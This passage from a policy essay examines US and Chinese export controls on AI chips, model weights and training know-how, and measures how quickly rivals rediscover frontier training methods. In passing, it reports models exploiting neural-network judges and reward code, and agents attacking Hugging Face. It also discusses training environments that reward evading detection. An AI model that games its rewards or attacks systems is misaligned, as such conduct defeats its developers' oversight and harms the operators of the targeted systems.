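The November 2026 rule takes another approach. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip controls. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them elsewhere, and data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore grew to meet the demand.

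Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure BIS uses to compare chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 chips, so some useful agent-training runs would fit under the limit.

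The rule has several measures against evasion. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centers, and it needs permission if it later starts renting more than the limit to a restricted company (National Law Review, 2026). If a data center can't or won't supply enough information about who owns its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The control can also apply when a customer from an unrestricted country is training a model for a Chinese company. Data centers that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

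A control on computing power works even when the training method is public, since a rival still needs chips to use the method. Officials can inspect a data center's records, but they would struggle to find out what one engineer told another. The control also doesn't interfere with publication or with conversations among a laboratory's staff. But it can't stop a rival from using the chips it has more efficiently, and supporters of controls on know-how want to close that gap.

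The legal basis of the rule is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider didn't send the customer any commodity, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it clearer authority. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. BIS now argues that some rental arrangements already broke a rule it issued in 2023. A court could read the existing statute as broadly as BIS does, but the bureau's support for the bill will make that reading harder to defend.

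### Could the United States license publication?

To cover published know-how with export controls, the government would have to narrow the exclusion for published information. The exclusion already has two exceptions. Some encryption software remains subject to the EAR after publication unless the source code meets separate conditions. Certain digital files for making guns also remain subject to the EAR when posted on the internet, if they are "ready for insertion" into a machine tool or 3D printer that can produce the weapon.

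The gun exception is a useful model for supporters of licensing. It applies only to files that a machine can use directly, so a written explanation of how guns work remains unrestricted. A collection of vulnerable programs in containers, with scripts that reward each successful break-in, is fairly similar to such a file, because a group with an open model and a public training framework could load it and begin training. BIS could add a third exception for such collections without affecting algorithm papers or environments for ordinary bug repair.

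A license requirement for publication would face a First Amendment challenge that controls on chips and private emails mostly avoid. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which people need the government's permission before they speak. A recipe written in ordinary prose is clearly speech. Opponents would argue that code is speech too, because programmers read it to learn, criticise and exchange ideas. For example, an outsider may need to read reward code to discover why a model cheats.

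The government could answer that it wants to regulate what the code does when someone runs it, not the ideas it expresses. This argument is much stronger for a ready-made collection of break-in tasks than for a paper, but it is incomplete, because the scripts that operate a training run also show a reader what counts as success. A court would have to decide whether the danger justified the restriction and whether a narrower one could have achieved the same result.

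The procedure would matter as much as the definition. A researcher who waits a year for a license may lose most of the value of publishing, even if the government eventually approves. Officials might also reject a paper because it embarrassed an agency or a favoured company, and secret evidence would make that decision hard to challenge. Supporters of export control could partly address these problems with short deadlines, written reasons and prompt review by a judge. The unpublished letters to Anthropic came with few of these protections, and a university group would have far fewer lawyers than Anthropic.

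The present administration has shown little sign of wanting such a system. Its 2025 action plan encouraged open models, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the voluntary review framework for new AI models leaves out open-weight models. Even a willing government could restrain only publishers within its reach, so a license requirement for break-in environments would delay their spread only until a foreign developer published an equivalent.

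## China's proposed export controls on training technology

Many of the developers who could publish such an equivalent are Chinese, and China may soon have export controls of its own. On 16 October 2026, in Announcement 48, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed requiring licenses to export the weights of China's most advanced models and the methods used to train them. The American export control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, never covered training methods.

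The ministries want to add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which they have revised several times since 2001. Five of the additions concern biomedicine, 12 solar power and 23 AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six bans among the AI entries and 17 technologies that would need a licence. These are the entries closest to agent training, as summarised in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

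| Field | Banned | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and offered as a service; core technology of models that meet a test of compute, size or ranking |
| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Planning, multi-agent work, tool use and game-theoretic decision-making, above set thresholds |
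| Hacking | AI that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection, above set thresholds and able to attack the same sensitive systems | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks |

Other AI entries cover chip design, computing clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators, the detection of deepfakes, and translation between Chinese and minority languages.

### A draft catalogue and a duty already in force

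The new entries are still a draft. Comments closed on 15 November, but Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 1 and 3 December, still described them as a proposal. Until the ministries adopt a final catalogue, the new entries don't require anyone to get a licence, although an older entry may.

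A registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue replaces it. Under the ministry's questions and answers, reprinted by the technology news site IT之家 (2026), exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list. If it is, they must register before transferring ownership of it abroad, authorising its use abroad, or letting a foreign entity become the owner or actual controller of technology held in China. The ministry can add other cases. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

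Under the interim system, exporters would register their exports but would not need permission. The ministry said it wanted to learn how much demand there is for these exports and to guard against risks in the meantime. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a system, and suggests that Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license. Exporters would use the registration form to report the recipient, the end use, the secrecy grade and the circumstances of any export made without a contract. According to ChinaTalk, the last item is probably meant to cover open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group.

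### What counts as core technology

The entry on core technology covers a model's weights, key checkpoints (copies saved at important points in training), source code and architecture. It also covers techniques for optimising training and for making the finished model run faster. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies to check each of these separately, because a company may transfer one without transferring the model itself. A laboratory that sent a foreign partner only its training code could therefore need a licence.

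It is less clear how much of an agent-training package the entry covers. Reward code might count as underlying source code or as a technique for optimising training. The broken software projects on which a model practises are harder to fit under any of the headings. The entry is also hard to apply to methods that laboratories reuse, because it controls the technology of a particular model. If a laboratory trains a small model and a very large one with the same recipe, an official could treat the recipe as core technology of the large model, but the laboratory could reply that it is exporting the recipe for the small one.

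The entry covers any model that meets at least one of three tests. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI data to check Chinese models against the first two.

The first test is 10²⁶ operations of training compute, the same figure as in California's SB 53. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October 2026. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold.

The second threshold is two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models meet it: Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, ERNIE 5.0 from Baidu, and Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B from Alibaba. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai have no model that large, but each has one near or above one trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to pass the threshold.

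The parameter test catches models that the compute test misses because it counts total parameters, whereas compute depends on active ones. The name of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. By the rule of thumb for pretraining, the number of tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ operations is

D = 10²⁶ / (6 × 95 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.75 × 10¹⁴

or about 175 trillion. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. China is short of chips and its laboratories favour sparse designs, so a compute test alone would leave out nearly everything they build. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, and a laboratory that wanted to avoid the entry could stop at 1.9 trillion.

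The third test is whether a model ranks in the global top ten, which the ministries would judge from public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, the volume of calls to the model, safety, training efficiency or another measure. Kimi K3 qualified on at least one ranking when Moonshot released it in July. 观察者网's *从DeepSeek到K3* (2026) reported that the model led Frontend Code Arena, a leaderboard for building web interfaces, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

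The call-volume test could extend the controls to much smaller models. On OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to different models, the Chinese share of tokens used by American companies rose from 1.2% in December 2024 to 58% in July 2026, according to the Singapore newspaper The Business Times (2026). With a share that large, several Chinese models probably rank among the ten most used on the service. The ministries haven't said which rankings count, so nobody can say for certain which models meet the test.

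Akin notes that the ranking applies at the time of export. A model controlled in October could therefore fall outside the controls by spring if ten better ones have appeared. A new model may have no public ranking on the day of its release.

### Agents and hacking tools

Under the draft, the ministries would decide whether a company needs a licence by looking at how long a chain of tasks its agent can carry out, how accurate it is, how often it succeeds, and how well it can operate a computer system, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. A company wouldn't need a licence merely because its product is an agent. An agent that repairs calendar software uses planning and tools, so the technology behind it could require a licence if the agent performed well enough. The same kind of technology would move from the licence list to the banned list if the agent were a high-performance one for use in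 defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems.

The proposed controls distinguish between two uses of AI in hacking that the American debate tends to treat together. The ministries would ban exports of AI that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to get past security software, if it can attack sensitive systems. They would require a licence to export AI that finds vulnerabilities. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say this rule is lighter because the technology can be used for defence as well as attack.

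The distinction between vulnerability discovery and the banned technology is sensible, but a training environment can fall on either side of it. A collection of vulnerable programs that rewards a model for finding flaws would presumably count as vulnerability discovery. If someone adds a reward for evading an antivirus scanner, the collection starts to resemble the banned technology, even though the programs and most of the code are the same.

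### What openness changes

The AI entries would not cover technology already in the public domain, whether through open-source release, an academic paper or other means. Akin reads this exclusion as applying to the bans as well as the licensing requirements. Anyone anywhere could therefore still copy, fine-tune and host weights that Moonshot or Alibaba have already posted.

American rules let an author post a new recipe without a licence, whereas the Chinese ministry treats a new open-source release of restricted technology as an export. It offers an automatic licence that would let the release go ahead almost as soon as the developer files. It promised the same for joint research that uses overseas resources, for work on international standards, and for Chinese companies' own data centres abroad. These terms cover only restricted technology, so nobody could use them to publish something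 on the banned list for the first time.

The ministry also left some ways of selling access out of the proposed controls. A Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an API (an interface for other programs), a website or an app, or put a lightweight version on their devices, without an export licence. It would need a licence to install the full model on a foreign customer's machines. This distinction is reasonable, because only full installation gives the customer the technology and not just its answers. Selling closed access would therefore involve less paperwork than handing over weights.

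The entry on important data, a category of sensitive data in Chinese law, could also complicate an open release, because a company that trained a model on such data might need a licence to send the weights abroad even if the data never left China. The draft exempts models for which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, but the company must also show that the data didn't substantially improve research capability in the field it came from, that the company took security measures, and that the model doesn't reproduce the data. A second exception covers important data that the public can lawfully obtain.

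### Publishing weights now and code later

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing has trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters to repair software. It wants to publish the weights while the catalogue is still a draft, and the training code six months later. Suppose also that the ministries adopt the draft unchanged before the code is published.

The model passes the parameter test, so the weights are on the draft list and the registration duty may apply. An open licence lets people abroad use the weights, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal list licensing weights as an example of authorising use abroad. A cautious laboratory would register before uploading anything. It wouldn't need an export licence under the new entry, which isn't yet in force.

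Once the weights are public, they would stay outside the draft controls. The training code would be covered because the laboratory has kept it private. After the six months, the laboratory would have to file for an automatic licence before posting the code. To send it privately to a customer in Singapore before then, the laboratory would need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse.

If the model had been much smaller and listed only because it ranked eighth in the world, it might have dropped out of the top ten within six months, and the laboratory could then have exported the code freely. Waiting would not get the actual model past the parameter test, because it will always have 2.4 trillion parameters. If the code came with tasks that reward a model for writing malware that escapes detection, the laboratory would have to remove those tasks before publishing the rest, because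 automatic licences don't cover banned technology.

### Know-how that moves with a company

The registration duty also applies when no file crosses a border. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents and had moved to Singapore. The Ministry of Commerce reviewed the deal, and a security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, ended in the deal's reversal. An acquisition like this transfers what the staff know about building agents, including what they never wrote down.

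ChinaTalk sees the rule on changes of ownership or control as codifying the Manus case, in which officials relied on their power to review investments. In ChinaTalk's view, a similar sale would need an export licence under the revised catalogue, even if the company moved its headquarters.

That last point may be too strong. The registration rule covers technology held in China, and a start-up that had moved its code and engineers to Singapore years earlier could argue that it had no technology left in China to export. Officials could answer that the move was itself an export. The start-up's technology would also have to meet the thresholds for agents. Know-how can leave without a sale, too. An engineer who resigns and joins a foreign laboratory could tell her new colleagues much of what Meta would have bought. The registration rule doesn't name this case, though the ministry could add it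 later.

### Security, intellectual property or bargaining

Officials present the list as a security measure. The ministry warned that non-state groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure or defence systems, and it denied targeting any country. This security rationale fits the hacking entries well but the core technology entry poorly, because a model can reach the global top ten for training efficiency or popularity without being more dangerous than models ranked below it.

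That entry looks more like protection of intellectual property. ChinaTalk classifies it that way, along with the entries on chips and clusters, and classifies the hacking and training-data entries as state security, with the agents entry somewhere in between. The ministry also said that it would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced, which makes more sense for protecting a technological lead than for containing a danger. Chinese analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cited both national security and stopping the outflow of core technologies. Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, so Chinese officials may not see these as separate aims.

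The draft's lenient treatment of open-source releases is compatible with protecting intellectual property, because Chinese laboratories usually publish weights and keep their training code and data private. The draft would let them continue doing so with little difficulty, while giving officials a say over private transfers of the code and data that show how to build the next model.

Others may see the proposed controls as a bargaining tool. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue in recent years as a list of technologies that other countries depend on, mostly for processing rare earths and making magnets and batteries. China has adjusted related controls as its dealings with Washington changed. It suspended controls on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States for a year from November 2025. It then extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027, according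 to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). The ministry has also promised easier AI exports to fellow members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China launched in July.

The mineral controls show that Beijing is willing to bargain with export controls, but not that it drafted the AI entries for that purpose. Published weights give it little leverage because nobody can take them back. Threatening to withhold future models would give it more, and the promise to members of the new organisation is the best evidence that Beijing has thought of access as leverage.

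### Effects on open releases

Outside China, the companies with the most at stake are those that build on Chinese weights. The overseas edition of the *People's Daily* (人民日报海外版) reported in September, in *中国模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (2026), that a growing number of foreign AI companies were further training Chinese open-weight models to make their own products. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3 this way, but its starting model had only about a twentieth of the parameters that the new threshold requires, so only the ranking test could have covered it.

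Security teams also depend on Chinese open models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, restrictions on closed models prevented Hugging Face's staff from using them to examine the malicious code. According to The Business Times, the staff ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own servers instead.

If automatic licences work as the ministry describes, such users may notice very little. But Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks new compliance duties could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies, and that it is unclear how the fast procedure would work in practice (cited in Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The problem would be worst just before a launch, because a foreign cloud company that wants to offer a model from the first day needs the weights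 while they are still private, when the exclusion for public technology doesn't help.

Developers may also change their behaviour to avoid the rules. ChinaTalk points out that they have a reason to rush large releases out before the catalogue is final, because it will not cover anything already public by then. Some may keep a model below two trillion parameters. Even an automatic licence gives officials advance notice of a release, and a laboratory that depends on the government's goodwill might treat an informal request to wait as an order.

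Ending the release of open weights would be politically awkward for Beijing. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, Xi promised support for open-source models and offered AI as an "international public good". In September he said that China would create an open-source community for the BRICS countries. These commitments make a general ban on publishing weights unlikely, but they do not require laboratories to publish their training methods.

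China has already finalised a control on training software in one narrow field, legged robots. From 29 December 2026, a separate dual-use rule will require exporters to have a licence for data-collection and model-training systems designed specifically for these robots, according to IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026). The rule exempts motion-control technology used for basic research, but not training software used for the same purpose.

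The draft on large models is less strict, but it could still dissuade a laboratory that was undecided about publishing its training code. Foreign customers want the weights, so a laboratory gains users by publishing them, while training code mostly helps rivals and researchers. A laboratory that gains so little from releasing its code may not bother to apply for a licence, even if the ministry would grant one quickly.

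## Whether secrecy at frontier laboratories delays others

Frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their best training methods secret, though no law requires it. If rivals work out those methods within a few months anyway, secrecy delays them only that long. Restraint by an open developer may delay them even less, because another open developer could publish an equivalent in the meantime. If rivals need years, both kinds of restraint are much more useful.

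Secrecy accounts for only part of the time a rival takes to catch up:

delay from secrecy = time to catch up without the recipe − time to catch up with it

A rival that has the whole recipe still has to train a model, so training time must be subtracted from the rival's lag to find the delay caused by secrecy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as an illustrative length for a training run. At that length, if a rival releases a comparable model five months after the original, secrecy accounts for two of those months.

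### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The clearest test began in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not disclose how it had trained o1. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind, and published a paper describing how it was trained. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

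*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the sort of knowledge that frontier laboratories withhold. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, without the usual stage of fine-tuning on worked examples, rewarding it only for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Someone who had only used o1 would have struggled to guess many of DeepSeek's other choices. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and answer length both jumped. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long runs. When it trained the final R1 to be more helpful, it used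 one only for the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

By September 2024, DeepSeek's staff had already devised the algorithm, a version of the one in the calendar example, and the company was building its own base model. It may have learned from o1 mainly that the approach could work. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, since other laboratories put more effort into a breakthrough once they know it is possible.

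The four months between OpenAI's and DeepSeek's releases are a poor measure of how long rediscovery takes, because DeepSeek may have started before OpenAI's announcement and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks. This is hearsay, and Anthropic is one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world, but several others did follow within months.

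In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. The team knew only the general features of the system's design. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, the team's model scored about 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Details that DeepMind had kept private may explain part of that difference.

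How independently DeepSeek worked is still disputed. Guo and colleagues say the base model's training data came only from web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added. But they acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. Outsiders can't tell how much this helped, because DeepSeek hasn't published the data.

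People also disagree about how far R1 caught up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a post based on the WeirdML benchmark, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but adds that it "did not actually catch up". In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) go further and claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They rate GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were released about a year and a half later, much more highly.

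R1 is good evidence that a strong rival can quickly reproduce training on problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about agents, which also need environments to train in. R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. DeepSeek predicted that an environment for tool use would not be hard to build, and by December 2025 it was generating such environments on a large scale for V3.2.

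### The measured delay

For a broader comparison, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and calculates, for each day, how long ago the best closed model was no better than that day's best open model. If the best open model on 1 May is level with the closed model that led on 1 January, the lag that day is four months. Epoch AI counts an open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations from resampled scores. This test is lenient, and the lag is longer if the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's.

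The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison for hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks that test particular skills, and simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer comparison, from October, based on an index of hacking ability.

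| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, attacks on simulated networks | AISI | Just under 7 months |
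| GLM-5.3, index of hacking ability | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

These lags have moved in different directions. Epoch AI's average for general ability was three months in the period up to October 2025 and has since grown, while AISI's estimate for hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since fallen. AISI considers its results from the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result on hacking, finding GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

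The true gap in general ability may be larger, because closed laboratories keep some of their best models unreleased and Epoch AI can't include those. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from testers running open models through outside hosting companies that degrade their performance.

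All these figures measure how long ago frontier models were as capable as the follower's models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this lag from a forecast of how long a follower will need to reach today's frontier. AISI likewise warns that its results don't predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026.

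Kimi K3's general benchmark scores would have been a misleading guide to its offensive hacking ability, the risk that most worries governments. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivalled leading American models on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treated the release as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But AISI and CAISI then tested K3 together and found it far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

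### Why the gap doesn't measure leaked know-how

A rival could know every secret of a frontier laboratory and still release a weaker model, because it has fewer chips, worse data or less experienced staff. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

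Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, give a figure that helps compare methods with compute. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lead of m months in methods is worth a compute advantage of

g = 2^(m/8)

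A four-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as much compute, and a one-year lead to having about 2.8 times as much. By the same formula, ten times as much compute is equivalent to about 27 months of progress in methods. This supports Epoch AI's view that copying other laboratories' methods cannot by itself make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

Open models trail by much less than 27 months, so other factors must be narrowing the gap. Open developers invent their own methods, and the difference in compute for individual training runs appears smaller than the difference in total spending. The formula also averages large and small discoveries together. Epoch AI considers reasoning models an unusually large gain in efficiency, so keeping that method secret for four months probably gave an advantage much larger than a factor of 1.4.

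How quickly others catch up also depends on the kind of advance. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4 with Llama-3-405B, whereas R1 came four months after o1's preview. One explanation is that matching GPT-4 required an enormous pretraining run, while o1 owed more to a method that a laboratory could apply to a model it already had.

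There is some evidence that secrecy hinders other developers. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what works. But frontier laboratories also use most of their compute for experiments, and some of the Chinese companies' experiments presumably test new ideas.

A more direct approach is to estimate how far ahead insiders' knowledge is. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that an outsider who joined a frontier company would learn about as much as they would from seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff whom Buck asked gave similar estimates. The figure covers safety research and model capabilities as well as algorithms, and nobody has surveyed the question properly, but it separates a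 lead in knowledge from a lead in chips.

### How methods get out

Training methods are hard to keep secret because many can be described briefly. DeepSeek's decision to double the length of attempts after 8,200 steps fits in one sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker might obtain such insights, and note that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough.

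Know-how most obviously leaves a laboratory when people change jobs. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* describes companies recruiting rivals' employees who might know the "secret sauce" behind a particular ability, but says that knowledge moves this way slowly and at high cost. Epoch AI notes that researchers move in both directions, so frontier laboratories also gain know-how from smaller ones. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, the law firm Fenwick advises companies to get assurances from new employees that they aren't bringing a former employer's secrets, and it expects more disputes. AI secrets are already central to some lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026). None of this shows how much useful know-how moves, since an engineer may remember the settings of a training run but be unable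 to take its environments.

People also reveal methods without changing jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider casual conversations and conference presentations major risks that technical controls can't prevent. Researchers also share ideas deliberately by publishing them, and Epoch AI observes that frontier laboratories still follow the academic literature. If open developers published less, they would therefore withhold some ideas from frontier laboratories as well as from attackers.

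Evidence on theft is thinner. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought spying through people highly feasible for all five classes of attacker they considered, including the least capable. These are expert judgements, not counts of thefts. *Lock Down the Labs*, an older essay from Situational Awareness, criticised laboratories for comparing their security with that of "random tech startups" instead of preparing for a hostile state.

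Rivals can also learn from a finished model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Such training copies a model's abilities more readily than it reveals how the developer produced them. Anyone who has a model's weights can sometimes detect the techniques its developer used.

A laboratory can make all this harder, but the precautions can slow its own research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection, based mainly on dividing knowledge so that few people know the whole method. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification and programmes to detect disloyal or careless staff. The top two, meant for the most capable state attackers, could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel and communication. The engineer who writes the tests for the calendar bug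 might then not be allowed to know the settings of the run. If a laboratory slowed its research by two months to protect a two-month lead, it would gain no advantage over its rivals.

### What a few months are worth

AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Defenders do need this time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Four months would be ample time to distribute such an update, but it might not be enough for a hospital whose equipment is hard to patch.

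A short lead could become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. If the leading laboratory's models let it do four months' work in one, a three-month lead would contain a year of progress at the old pace. At RAND's average rate, that year would be equivalent to 2.8 times the compute, versus 1.3 times for an ordinary three-month lead. *How useful is the information you get* similarly notes that two months of inside information might represent far more during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

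In April 2026 Epoch AI thought gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not transformative, and expected them to grow within a few years. The best reply to this argument is that followers would have AI to help them too. John Marsh, a trade secrets lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, asks how long it will be before AI can work out the recipe for Coca-Cola from the ingredients listed on the can. A model that can design and run experiments might reconstruct a training method in the same way. The leader would keep its advantage only if it had more chips to run such models, or kept the best ones for its own use.

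Most of the evidence on rediscovery also concerns some of the world's most capable developers. A criminal group might never have worked out R1's method, but it could download the weights and several smaller versions as soon as DeepSeek released them. If DeepSeek had kept everything private, it might have delayed such a group for longer than OpenAI's secrecy delayed DeepSeek, at least until another developer published an equivalent. Fast rediscovery therefore shows that restraint does little to slow other leading laboratories, not that restraint by open developers is useless.

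### What secrecy hides from safety researchers

Secrecy also delays people who are looking for faults. Buck and Anders write that company staff have information that outsiders get later or never, and that insiders know more about safety research, among other things. An outside researcher may spend months on a problem that a laboratory has already solved, or fail to study one that the laboratory has noticed but not disclosed.

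When DeepSeek published its finding about reward hacking with neural judges, it warned other developers of the problem and gave outsiders a reason to look for it in models trained with such judges. It also spared its rivals a failed experiment. A laboratory that shares lessons of this kind will often have to give away some of its know-how.

Stronger security could also hide faults in the reward code from a laboratory's own staff. If one team sees only the code and another sees only the model's attempts, neither may realise that the model is being rewarded for cheating.

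## How much practical skill a published recipe leaves out

A rival that obtains a laboratory's recipe, from a paper or from a former employee, still has to make it work. Sociologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for practical skill that people gain by doing and that written instructions don't convey. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, give the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain. If training agents depends heavily on such skill, a published recipe reveals less than it seems to, and governments that want to slow a rival should worry more about visits and job offers than about papers. If the skill can be built into software, the recipe and the software together may be enough for a rival to succeed.

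### The laser and the bomb

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at each. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

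A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how to arrange them. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalled that people working from a laser's circuit diagram naturally set the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser knew to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

Written information could also mislead. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A group that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

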